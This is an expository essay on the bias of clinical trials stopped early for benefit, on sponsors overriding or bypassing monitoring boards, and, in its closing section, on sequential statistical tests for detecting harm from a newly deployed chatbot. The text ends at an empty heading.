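In *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2005), Montori, Devereaux and colleagues searched the medical literature for trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work. They found 143 such trials. Five leading journals had published 92 of them. On average, the trials had enrolled 63% of the planned patients. The decision to stop was based on a median of only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median relative risk was 0.53, so the treatment appeared to prevent almost half of the events.

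Montori and colleagues considered many of these effects implausibly large. One trial of the heart drug bisoprolol in surgery patients stopped after 112 of a planned 266 patients and reported a relative risk of 0.09, a 91% reduction. Similar drugs had reduced risk by 15% to 35% in tens of thousands of heart patients, and a later trial of a similar drug in 496 surgery patients found no significant effect.

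Trials with fewer events reported larger effects. Much of this pattern follows from the stopping limits themselves. If the two groups are the same size and the outcome is fairly uncommon, then approximately:

Z = ½ × √D × |ln RR|

Here D is the total number of events and RR is the relative risk. With 66 events, Z reaches 2.80 only if the relative risk is about 0.50 or lower. With 500 events, a relative risk of 0.78 is low enough. A typical truncated trial with 66 events was therefore almost certain to report a very large effect, whatever the treatment's true effect.

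This finding does not show how far the trials' estimates were from the truth, since some treatments really do halve the risk. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, tried to measure the error by comparing truncated trials with other trials of the same question. They started with 195 truncated trials and looked for systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question. These reviews contained 2,488 trials. Assessors who could not see the results judged how closely each trial matched a truncated one. The researchers excluded more than four in five, mostly because the match was too loose, which left 91 truncated trials and 424 others, covering 63 questions.

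For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the others. The average ratio was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). So if a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the other trials, the truncated trials would typically show a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

The gap again depended heavily on the number of events:

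| Events in the truncated trial | Relative risk needed to reach a Z of 2.80 | Ratio of relative risks, truncated trials to others |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Below 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 200 to 500 | Between 0.67 and 0.78 or lower, depending on the count | 0.65 |
| More than 500 | 0.78 is low enough | 0.88 |

After adjusting for the number of events, the researchers found no significant difference in how much trials with and without a formal stopping rule overestimated the effect. A formal rule limits how often a useless drug appears to work, but it is not designed to make the estimated effect accurate. Bassler and colleagues recommended rules that require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

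### The statisticians' objections

Four groups of researchers objected to the study in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in the journal *JAMA*. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared it to a trial in which researchers wait to see how patients do, assign those who did well to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and then report a difference. Trials stop early because their results look good, so they will look better than trials that did not stop.

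Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a subset of its results. In their view, a trial design that allows early stopping has negligible bias, because its estimates are nearly right on average.

This selection could by itself produce a ratio close to 0.71, as the imagined pneumonia trials show. In the trials that stop, measured mortality falls on average from 12% to 6.9%, a relative risk of about 0.58. In those that continue, it falls to 9.3%, a relative risk of about 0.77. The ratio of the two relative risks is about 0.74, even though every drug has the same effect and every board follows its rule. A ratio of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that boards are stopping trials improperly.

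But a doctor who reads one of the stopped trials will expect the drug to save 51 lives per 1,000 patients when it really saves 30. The average estimate is 7% too high over all trials, as the critics say, and 70% too high over the trials that stopped, as Bassler and colleagues say. Doctors reading a single trial report usually need the second figure. They are also more likely to see the exaggerated results, since leading journals published 68% of the stopped trials in the study and 30% of the others.

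The critics also objected to the comparison group, arguing that trials that could have stopped early but didn't will understate the effect and widen the gap. This makes little difference in the imagined trials, where comparing the stopped trials with the true effect instead changes the ratio from 0.74 to 0.77. It probably mattered even less in the real study, where only 13% of the comparison trials reported a planned stopping rule.

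The matching was a more serious weakness. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney gave the example of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug. Two truncated trials had tested it in women who had had surgery to remove their tumours, but two of the three comparison trials were in women whose cancer had already spread, where one would expect a different effect. The third, in patients like those in the truncated trials, found a benefit at least as large as those trials had. Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori replied that the ratio for all the blood and cancer trials was 0.75, close to the overall figure. They also cited a second analysis, which compared the truncated trials with all the trials pooled, including the truncated ones, and gave a ratio of 0.85, still a substantial overestimate.

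In 2009 Freidlin and Korn asked whether stopping early itself causes the exaggeration. According to *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026), they found that trials that stop early usually do not exaggerate the effect much more than comparable positive trials of fixed size. In the pneumonia example, the fairest comparison is probably between the 21% of trials that stop early, whose estimates are 70% too high, and the 21% of fixed-size trials with the best results, whose estimates are 49% too high. Stopping early adds to the exaggeration because the trial ends with less data, but most of it would occur anyway if readers paid attention only to the best results.

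Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that trials that stop early tend to overstate the effect, and said that researchers should more often use the available methods to correct the estimate. They did not think the overstatement was a reason to keep trials going. If a treatment clearly saves lives, they saw serious ethical problems in randomising more patients just to measure the benefit more precisely. Their argument seems right when the alternative is death and the side effects are mild. It is less persuasive when the side effects are serious, because the decision to use the treatment may then depend on the size of the benefit.

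### Combining stopped trials with others

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, usually giving more weight to those with more information. Guidelines from GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, advise reviewers to repeat the analysis without trials that were stopped early and to trust the second result more if the two disagree.

In the pneumonia example, this advice would make the estimate worse. Excluding the trials that stopped early would give 2.7 points, which is 9% too low, while including them with their proper weight would give the correct 3.0. *Meta-analysis of clinical trials with early stopping* (Schou and Marschner, 2013) concludes more generally that excluding truncated trials causes bias and including them does not. Trials that could have stopped but continued tend to understate the effect, so *Treatment effect estimates for nontruncated trials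 need adjustment when conducting sensitivity analyses* (Schou, Marschner and Askie) points out that a reviewer who excludes the truncated trials should also correct the remaining ones.

Law, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing precision-weighted bias as a performance measure*, propose a formal version of the last row of the pneumonia table:

Precision-weighted bias = E[W(Y − θ)] / E[W]

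Y is a trial's estimate, θ is the true effect, W is the amount of information in the trial, and E is the average over all the ways the trial could turn out. A design can have ordinary bias but no precision-weighted bias, which is the kind that affects a meta-analysis.

A trial design that can stop only for futility gave estimates that were 0.95 percentage points too low on average when the true response rate was 50%. Adding one such trial to a meta-analysis of nine ordinary trials changed the combined estimate by only 0.005 points, because the trials that stopped early had the lowest estimates but also the least weight.

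This reassurance is limited because Law and colleagues studied meta-analyses that assume the treatment has the same effect in every trial. Many reviewers, including Bassler and colleagues, instead allow the true effect to vary between trials. When results differ widely, that method weights large and small trials more equally, so some of the 7% error that occurs when trials count equally can return.

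The cancellation also depends on there being trials that were not stopped early, and on their results being published. In *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler and colleagues accepted that meta-analyses of trials with appropriate stopping rules overestimate effects only trivially on average. But they listed situations in which trials stopped early would get too much weight. Journals may publish the other trials late or not at all, or a trial stopped early may come at the start of research on a treatment and have few successors. It may even have a "freezing" effect, in which nobody runs another trial because giving patients the placebo now seems unethical.

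Hao Wang, Gary Rosner and Steven Goodman used simulations in 2016 to study how much early stopping inflates estimates and what happens when it prevents further research. If an early stop in the first pneumonia trial of each drug always prevented further research, the only evidence for 21% of the drugs would be an estimate that was 70% too high on average. It is less clear how often early stops actually prevent further research. Murad, Guyatt and colleagues (2017), in *Randomized trials addressing a similar question are commonly published after a trial*, found that similar trials are often published after one that stopped early. Some of these may have been under way when the first trial stopped, so their publication does not show that researchers were still willing to start new ones.

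### Looking later and waiting for more events

The simplest way to reduce the exaggeration is to delay the first look. If the boards in the pneumonia example looked after three-quarters of the data instead of half, the trials that stopped would overstate the benefit by about 30% instead of 70%. If they looked after a quarter of the data, fewer than 1% of trials would stop, but the estimated benefit in those that did would be about three times the true one. The LIGHT trial showed why very early results deserve particular suspicion.

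A stricter limit helps less than one might expect. In *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, Liu and Garrison (2022) simulated a million trials modelled on a typical truncated trial from Montori's review. Their simulation included drugs of varying effectiveness, unlike the pneumonia example. A panel of doctors and pharmacists had estimated that half of new drugs for common conditions have no effect, 39% reduce risk by about 15%, 6% work much better than that, and 5% do harm.

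The trials that stopped early reported a median risk reduction of 55%, but the median true reduction was 39%. The drug was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of them, so early stopping mostly misled readers about how much a drug helped rather than whether it did. The overestimate barely changed as the stopping limit rose from a Z of 2 to 3. Even with a limit of 4, the typical estimate was 11 percentage points too high.

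The number of events mattered much more. With about 250 events or more, the typical overestimate fell below 5 percentage points, whether or not the trial stopped early. Bassler and colleagues had suggested a minimum of 500. JUPITER had 393 main events, which would meet the minimum of 250 but not the one of 500.

However, a fixed minimum would be hard to defend in some trials. HPTN 052 had recorded only 28 linked infections when its board recommended releasing the results. Waiting for 250 would have let about nine times as many people catch HIV in order to measure more precisely an effect that was already obviously large. Liu and Garrison propose their minimum for drugs that prevent heart disease in general practice, where patients have less to lose by waiting and doctors may prescribe the drug to millions.

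### Correcting the estimate

Researchers can also correct the estimate after the trial stops, but 129 of the 143 trial reports that Montori and colleagues reviewed gave no adjusted result. One exception was a trial in intensive care, where intensive insulin treatment first appeared to cut deaths by 42%. Adjusting for four interim analyses lowered the estimate to 32%.

Montori and colleagues also adjusted the results of a trial of longer treatment with warfarin, a blood thinner, after hip replacement. One of 184 patients on the longer treatment had developed a clot, compared with 9 of 176 others. The adjustment, for which they cite the B-value method, changed the relative risk from 0.11 to 0.29 and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.24. This seems too harsh, because 0.24 is roughly the p-value the trial would have ended with if the longer treatment had done nothing for the remaining two-thirds of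 the patients.

Gentler methods give results that depend on which kind of bias they are meant to remove. An overall correction estimates the true effect as the value at which the average estimate from all trials, stopped or not, would equal the observed result. A conditional correction does the same using only trials that stop at the same look. Shrinkage instead combines the result with a prior, which pulls large estimates towards more plausible values. The table applies each method to a pneumonia trial that stops halfway, using the earlier sceptical prior, which is centred on no effect and has the weight of a quarter of the planned trial.

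| Observed fall in the death rate | After overall correction | After conditional correction | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 points | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4.7 points | 4.4 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 4.5 points | 4.2 | A rise of 2.7 | 3.0 |

The overall correction changes little because the overall bias was already small. Several statisticians quoted in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) say that most available methods target overall bias and have little effect on conditional bias.

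The conditional correction is right on average across stopped trials but very unstable. An observed fall of 5.1 points in the death rate becomes 3.0, while an observed fall of 4.5 becomes an increase, although only about five deaths separate the two results. Stopped trials look much alike whether or not the drug works. Even a useless drug, in the rare trial that stops halfway, appears to cut the death rate by 4.7 points on average. The corrected estimate therefore depends on very small differences, and it can indicate harm in a trial that stopped because the drug looked so good. The warning in the title of another paper, *Conditional bias reduction can be dangerous* (2018), seems fair.

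Shrinkage is steadier and comes close to the true effect here. Goodman, Berry and Wittes recommend it for a single trial. But for the trials that continue, the same prior would shrink the average result from 2.7 points to 2.2, further from the true 3.0. Drugs as effective as these would justify a more optimistic prior.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true effect in only about 88% of the pneumonia trials that stop halfway. FDA's version of the draft E20 guideline asks sponsors to plan in advance how they will adjust both the estimate and its interval for interim looks. Under the guideline, the main estimate should generally have "limited to no bias", but the section on estimation does not specify whether this applies to the trials that stop early or to all trials together. If it applies to all trials together, a correction could meet the standard while leaving most of the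 exaggeration in the trials that stop early.

No single correction works well in every case, so a trial report could give the ordinary estimate alongside an overall correction and a shrunken estimate, and state the prior used for the shrinkage. Readers also need to know how the trial came to stop. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), the current guide to reporting randomised trials, asks authors to say why a trial stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played in it.

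## When sponsors and funders override or bypass the board

A monitoring board makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to follow them. If the board in the imagined pneumonia trial advised stopping because of bleeding, the company could keep enrolling patients unless regulators made it stop. The company could also end the trial the day after the board advised continuing, and hardly anyone could make it finish.

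Public sponsors also make the final decision. The Women's Health Initiative included a second trial, of oestrogen alone, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. By late 2003 its results had not crossed a stopping boundary, and the board was divided over whether to stop. NIH ended the treatment in February 2004, mainly because oestrogen raised the risk of stroke without preventing heart disease. Overriding a divided board to protect healthy volunteers is fairly easy to defend, but an override is harder to defend when a sponsor acts for its own reasons.

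### Why sponsors usually follow the advice

A company that ignores its board's warning takes a legal risk, because patients who are harmed can sue and the board's written recommendation would show what the company knew. Even following the advice may not prevent lawsuits. In September 2004 the board of the Vioxx trial APPROVe recommended stopping the study because of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug that month but still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle US claims. A company that ignores its board also risks losing the trust of hospitals, which it needs to recruit patients for its next trial, and of regulators, who must believe its results.

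An ethics committee can suspend its approval of a trial if patients suffer unexpected serious harm, and FDA can impose a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way. When FDA suspends a trial, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. One ground for a hold is an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. Unless the danger is immediate, FDA tries to settle the matter with the sponsor before imposing a hold.

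These powers depend on good information, and the board usually reports to the sponsor. FDA's 2024 draft says that a sponsor must investigate whether it has to report a board's safety recommendation. If the sponsor concludes that the drug may well have caused an excess of serious, unexpected events, it must send FDA the finding. If it concludes that chance is the more likely explanation, FDA recommends but does not require that it report the board's advice. FDA can ask for the board's records after the trial ends, which makes hiding a warning risky but comes too late to protect the trial's patients.

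Board members can also resign, and if they all left at once, investigators and regulators would want to know why. The threat of resigning is weaker if the charter forbids members to explain themselves, as one of the charters Eckstein and colleagues examined did. Resigning also removes the only people who have been following the results.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine trial

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic disease. The figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Twice as many participants had received the vaccine as the placebo, so 79% implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group.

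The trial's board had seen newer data. That night it wrote to AstraZeneca and two US government agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. The board put the efficacy at 69% to 74%. Soon after midnight, NIAID said in a statement, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, that the board was concerned the company might have used outdated information. NIAID urged the company to work with the board on releasing up-to-date figures.

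Accounts of the letter differ in tone. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), drawing on *The New York Times*, reports that the board accused the company of deliberately misleading the public. NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, was milder in remarks quoted in NTD's *AstraZeneca May Have Used Outdated Information in COVID-19 Vaccine Trial*, calling the letter "a rather harsh note" about data that might be "misleading a bit".

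AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from a planned analysis of data up to February 17, and that a preliminary look at the fuller data gave consistent results, as HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021) reports. On March 25 the company published the fuller analysis, which put efficacy at 76% based on 190 cases. The 49 additional cases imply an efficacy of only about 66%, which helps explain the board's concern, but with so few cases the true figure could have been anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The trial's final report later that year put efficacy at 74%.

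The board's access to a public agency mainly sped up the correction. The VIGOR dispute had also concerned a cut-off date that left out unfavourable events, but that board dealt only with Merck, and the journal's readers waited five years to learn about the three missing heart attacks. Readers of AstraZeneca's results learned of the problem within a day and had new figures within three. WHYY's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine trial data questioned by safety board* describes the board as an independent group within NIAID, so it could complain to an official who could speak publicly, and not only to the company.

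The public statement cast further doubt on a vaccine that more than a dozen countries had suspended that month after reports of blood clots. The vaccine's estimated efficacy then fell by three points. The FDA would have examined the full data before authorising the vaccine in the United States, and a private letter with a deadline of a day or two might have produced the same correction with less alarm. But AstraZeneca had announced that the board found no safety concerns, so readers could easily have assumed that the board also endorsed the 79% efficacy figure.

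### CONVINCE

Publicity is less useful when a sponsor no longer wants the trial. CONVINCE, a trial in about 16,500 people, was meant to show that a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, was as good as two older drugs at preventing strokes, heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. In April 2000 the company running the trial, G.D. Searle, became part of Pharmacia, according to HealthDay's *A Promising Blood Pressure Trial Cut Short*. The trial then ended two years early. Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that the sponsor gave only "commercial reasons" for stopping. It closed the trial before unblinding the results, so it was not reacting to signs of harm, benefit or futility.

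When the CONVINCE trial ended early, all the patients had enrolled and only the follow-up remained. Wellbery, in *COER Verapamil Is Ineffective in Preventing CV Disease*, notes that the trial had recorded fewer than a third of its planned events. Patients on verapamil had 364 events and those on the older drugs had 365, for a hazard ratio of 1.02 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.18. Verapamil might therefore have lowered the rate of these events by as much as 12% or raised it by as much as 18%. With three times as many events and the same ratio, the interval would have narrowed to about 0.94 to 1.11, which would have been useful. The American College of Cardiology's *Controlled ONset Verapamil INvestigation of Cardiovascular Endpoints Trial* (2010) calls the early end a major flaw.

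The lead investigator, Henry Black, told HealthDay that the trial had been "within a few events" of showing that verapamil was better. That cannot be true of the main outcome, on which the groups were almost identical. Heart attacks were 18% less frequent on verapamil, but strokes were 15% more frequent.

When the results appeared in *JAMA* in 2003, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie condemned the decision in an editorial. They argued that medical research carries a social duty that "transcends quarterly business plans" (quoted in the Sun Journal). Psaty added that such decisions would discredit companies and make it harder to recruit patients. Catherine DeAngelis, the journal's editor, said the decision might be understandable economically but was still ethically wrong.

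A company can reply that money spent on an unpromising product cannot fund better research, and that firms would start fewer trials if they could not withdraw from them. This is a reasonable argument for cancelling a trial before it enrols anyone, but a much weaker one for stopping CONVINCE, whose participants had already taken their assigned drugs for about three years. The loss to medical knowledge was smaller than it might have been, because a larger trial, ALLHAT, soon suggested that drugs of verapamil's general type work about as well as diuretics, but the sponsor could not have known this when it stopped CONVINCE.

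### The US grant terminations of 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration began cancelling NIH research grants that did not fit its priorities. Many concerned diversity, the health of LGBTQ+ people or Covid-19, as Simon (2026), in *Cuts That Will Never Heal*, recounts. Vishal Patel and colleagues counted the clinical trials affected, in a research letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Of 11,008 NIH-funded trials active between February 28 and August 15, 383 lost a grant, or about 1 in 30. AJMC's *NIH Grant Terminations Disrupt 1 in 30 Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the status of those trials at the time:

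| Status when the grant ended | Trials |
|---|---|
| Already completed | 140 |
| Recruiting | 134 |
| Not yet recruiting | 53 |
| Under way, no longer recruiting | 43 |
| Enrolling by invitation | 13 |

Only about half of the 383 trials were enrolling or following participants. News reports often said that 74,000 people were affected. That figure (74,311) covers people in the 43 trials that had finished recruiting, some of whom may still have been receiving treatment, but leaves out anyone who had joined the 134 trials that were still recruiting. A commentary described in Boston University's *Researchers Highlight Ethical Concerns When Clinical Trials Are Cut Short* (2025) gives a much larger number, 689,000, because it counts all the people that more than 200 trials had planned to involve.

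Andrew Nixon, a health department spokesman, told Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025) that the cancelled research had probably put "ideological agendas over scientific rigor". Even if true, that would be a better reason to refuse a new grant than to abandon patients mid-trial. Simon points out that people taking psychiatric drugs need to come off them gradually to avoid withdrawal symptoms and a higher risk of suicide. Psaty, who had criticised the end of CONVINCE 22 years earlier, reviewed some of the list of halted trials for Scientific American's *Halted NIH Clinical Trials List Reveals Slashed Treatments* and said the cuts broke a promise to participants and exposed them to potential unanticipated harms.

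There seems to be no published account of whether NIH consulted any monitoring boards. Where NIH chose grants by topic, a trial's interim results would not have affected the choice. But the boards that NIH's own policy requires for many multi-site trials could at least have advised which patients needed to keep taking a drug, and for how long.

The courts gave uneven protection against the terminations. The Supreme Court let $783 million of them go ahead in August 2025. *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health* reports that legal action reversed some or most of the cancellations, but that an interruption can damage a trial beyond repair. According to Simon, research institutions have a better chance of bringing such a case than the patients do.

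The closure of the US Agency for International Development in January 2025 halted other trials abroad. Public Citizen's *The Trump Administration’s Stop-Work Order and Funding Freeze* (2025) lists 32 that were probably affected, with up to 94,150 participants. It documented much less harm than these totals suggest. It confirmed 13 of the 32, and found that seven trials had lost their funding before enrolling anyone or after analysing their data. One trial reported minor safety problems.

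### How often trials stop for business reasons

Sponsors that end a trial early can state why on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Williams, Tse and colleagues (2015), in *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, read the entries for 905 such trials. Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, used AI to help sort 2,202 more.

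| Stated reason | Williams and colleagues, all fields | Rivera and colleagues, heart and circulatory disease |
|---|---|---|
| Slow recruitment | 350 (39%) | 946 (43%) |
| Harm, benefit or futility | 193 (21%) | 350 (16%) |
| Business or sponsor decision | 77 (9%) | 262 (12%) |
| Funding | 34 (4%) | 228 (10%, including administrative reasons) |
| No clear reason | 93 (10%) | 181 (8%) |

Business decisions are a more common reason for stopping early in the kinds of trial that tend to have boards. Among the larger phase 3 and 4 trials that Rivera and colleagues studied, they account for 110 of 524 early stops, almost as many as futility (122). *Determinants of clinical trial failure in multiple sclerosis* attributes 19 of 71 failed trials to business decisions.

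Sponsor or business decisions may be a growing share of the reasons companies give for stopping trials. The Priority Review's *Among industry trials that gave a stop reason* (2026), an automated analysis of the registry, finds that they made up 31.5% of the reasons given in 2016 and 63.5% in 2025. Part of the increase comes from a larger share of small, early trials. The method is also rough, since a check found that only 20 of 26 entries labelled as sponsor decisions clearly belonged there.

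None of these figures measures how often sponsors bypassed a board, because many of the trials would not have had one. The stated reasons for stopping are also hard to interpret. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) classified 28,561 stopped trials and compared them with genetic evidence on whether each drug was aimed at the right target. That evidence was weaker than usual even for trials whose sponsors cited business reasons or slow recruitment. Some of those sponsors had probably lost confidence in the drug.

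Financial and scientific reasons for stopping a trial can also be hard to separate. *A double-blind multi-centre randomised placebo-controlled trial of doxycycline in women* describes a trial in women with recurrent miscarriage that stopped recruiting in October 2022. Its first interim analysis had not met the criteria for futility, and the board saw no safety problem. The reasons for stopping included slow recruitment, weaker evidence for how the drug might work, and the funder's reluctance to pay for an extension. The paper nonetheless describes further recruitment as "futile".

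Reports could make such decisions easier to judge by stating who had seen which results. *Repeat Ablation for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*, the report of a small German heart trial, does this well. The funder, Boston Scientific, withdrew its money because of slow recruitment, and no monitoring board took part in the decision. But the report states that nobody had seen outcomes by treatment group at the time, so readers can rule out that the company withdrew because it disliked the results.

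### Making it harder to walk away

Ethics committees could check before a trial starts that it has enough money to finish, but few seem to do so. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad (2026), in *Institutional Review Board Obligations Regarding Study Funding Sufficiency*, looked at the public materials of 20 leading US research institutions and found only two that mentioned such a check. A check would not have helped with CONVINCE or the NIH grants, where the money existed and the funder withdrew it. It also would not have helped the seven children who had enrolled in a Roche trial for a rare genetic disorder when the company cancelled the trial to improve its "overall portfolio value".

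Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad propose contracts in which funders promise not to cancel a trial for financial reasons, or pay a penalty if they stop it for anything other than safety or effectiveness. They suggest that institutions demand these terms together, because a sponsor can respond to a single hospital's demands by going to another one. Institutions usually can't negotiate the terms of federal grants. A working group on Alzheimer's trials has recommended including the cost of an orderly ending in the original budget, which is more achievable. A trial that ended early might still fail to answer its question, but its participants would get the follow-up care they need.

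## Testing a deployed AI system for harm as data accumulate

The board of the imagined pneumonia trial met a few times to compare two groups of patients. A company releasing a new version of a chatbot also has to watch for harm and decide when the evidence is strong enough to act, but its data are very different. Suppose the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, and the company will tolerate serious harm in at most 1 in 10,000 of them. Evidence arrives every second, so nobody wants to wait for a planned meeting. But it may take weeks to learn whether a conversation did harm, and the company may update the system several times while collecting the evidence.

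If every user gets the new version on the same day, there is no control group. A rise in complaints might then come from the new version, a news story that changed what people ask about, or a new button that made complaining easier.

### Creating a control group

Software companies solve the last problem with a canary test, in which a small, randomly chosen share of users gets the new version first. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this. A second random group uses a copy of the old version over the same period, so outside events affect both groups alike.

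Netflix's developers had been repeatedly running statistical tests designed for a single look at the data, hoping to catch faults early. Armitage and colleagues had measured the error this causes in 1969. Lindon and colleagues replaced these tests with one that stays valid however often developers look. The new test compares whole distributions, because an update can make a few users wait far longer for a video without changing the average wait. They also added a rule for stopping when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since a test of a harmless update would otherwise usually run forever.

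*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proposes a method developers can also use to compare counts of bad events, such as errors. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's users get the new version and another 1% serve as controls. If the versions are equally safe, each serious harm is equally likely to come from either group. If the new version is twice as harmful, about two-thirds of the harms will come from its users. The company can make this comparison without knowing the normal rate of harm. However, the comparison would miss harms that spread beyond the users, such as a false rumour that reaches both groups.

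### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Alpha spending divides the permitted error among a limited number of looks at the data. When data arrive constantly, an anytime-valid test is more convenient. Most such tests use an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, here that the rate of harm is at most 1 in 10,000. An e-process is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, no matter when or why testing stops.

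An e-process works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. In that case no way of betting or of choosing when to quit makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck:

P(the e-process ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching c. The average final fortune is then at least c times the probability of reaching c. Since the average cannot exceed 1, the probability cannot exceed 1/c. An alarm that goes off when the fortune reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as an extension of Markov's inequality to all times at once.

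The likelihood ratio is a simple e-process. Suppose the company tests its acceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 against an alternative of 2 in 10,000. Each harmful conversation multiplies the ratio by 0.0002/0.0001, or 2. Each harmless one multiplies it by 0.9998/0.9999, which is very slightly less than 1. At the acceptable rate, the average multiplier is:

0.0001 × 2 + 0.9999 × (0.9998/0.9999) = 1

If the true rate is lower, the average multiplier is below 1, so the 5% limit still holds. After n conversations and k harms, the ratio is approximately 2^k × e^(−n/10,000), which gives these alarm points:

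| Serious harms so far | Alarm if they occur within | Harms expected by then at the acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,700 conversations | 0.5 |
| 10 | 39,400 conversations | 3.9 |
| 16 | 80,900 conversations | 8.1 |
| 20 | 108,700 conversations | 10.9 |

Fewer than five harms can never trigger the alarm, because four would raise the ratio to 16 at most.

The alarm goes off when the logarithm of the ratio reaches ln 20, or 3.00, so the time to detection depends on how fast the logarithm rises. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, each 10,000 conversations bring two harms on average and raise the logarithm by 2 × 0.693 − 1, or 0.386. Dividing 3.00 by 0.386 gives about 78,000 conversations and 16 harms. The actual averages are slightly higher, at about 84,000 and 17, because each harm doubles the ratio, which therefore usually overshoots 20. With 1% of users on the new version, detection would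 take a little over eight days on average.

### The cost of looking all the time

This overshoot also makes the test stricter than it needs to be. The chance of a false alarm in the chatbot example is about 4% rather than 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for this gap and uses it to lower the threshold. The company could lower its threshold from 20 to about 16, which would save about 6,000 conversations.

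Planned looks are less flexible than continuous testing but have more power. A single test after 124,000 conversations, with an alarm at 19 or more harms, would have a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a 90% chance of detecting a doubled rate of harm. By the same point, the continuous test would have detected the doubling only about 80% of the time, but half of its alarms would come within about 61,000 conversations. Five planned looks with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary would take roughly 93,000 conversations on average, if they reduced the sample by the same proportion as in the pneumonia trial.

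de la Peña and colleagues show how much a fixed end date can help. In their example, a continuous test has 150 tosses to detect a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. With the usual threshold of 20, it succeeds 64% of the time. If the tester promises to stop at 150 tosses, the threshold can fall to about 13, and the test succeeds 71% of the time. The error guarantee no longer holds if the tester then keeps going. So planned looks suit a release stage of fixed length, while a continuous test is safer when nobody knows how long monitoring will last.

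The choice of alternative matters more than either of these adjustments. If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, the chatbot alarm goes off after only about 13,000 conversations. At 1.5 in 10,000 it takes about 800,000, and below about 1.44 in 10,000 it may never go off, even if the rate is unacceptable. The company can reduce this problem by dividing its bets among several alternatives.

A control group also requires more data, because the company has to estimate the normal rate as well as the new one. Detecting a doubled rate by comparing two equal groups takes about 55 harms in total and roughly 180,000 conversations in each group. The extra data seem worth collecting when the normal rate is uncertain, since an error in it could easily be as large as the increase the company is looking for.

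### Late labels and changing systems

These figures assume that the company learns immediately which conversations did harm. Reviewers who could check 1,000 conversations a day would need 12 weeks to check 84,000. An automatic classifier is faster, but if it wrongly flags just 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, the rate of harm will seem to have doubled. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a paper from July 2026, compares methods, including e-processes, for flagging toxic or malicious conversations while they are still in progress. Flagging conversations at that stage raises the same problem of false flags.

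A company could watch for unusual inputs while it waits to learn the true outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this approach on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, adding artificial changes and hiding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring caught every change that affected what the transactions looked like. It missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent, and no method that uses only the inputs could have caught them. A monitor that checked only users' questions would likewise miss a chatbot update that gave worse answers to the same questions.

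Updates can also delay an alarm. Suppose the old version of the chatbot caused only 5 harms in 100,000 conversations, which would bring the likelihood ratio down to about 0.0015. If an update then raised the rate of harm to twice the acceptable level, the alarm would take about 250,000 conversations instead of 84,000, because the new evidence would first have to cancel out the old version's good record. Restarting the test with each version avoids this delay but gives every version a new chance of a false alarm. With ten versions, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 40%.

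### WATCH

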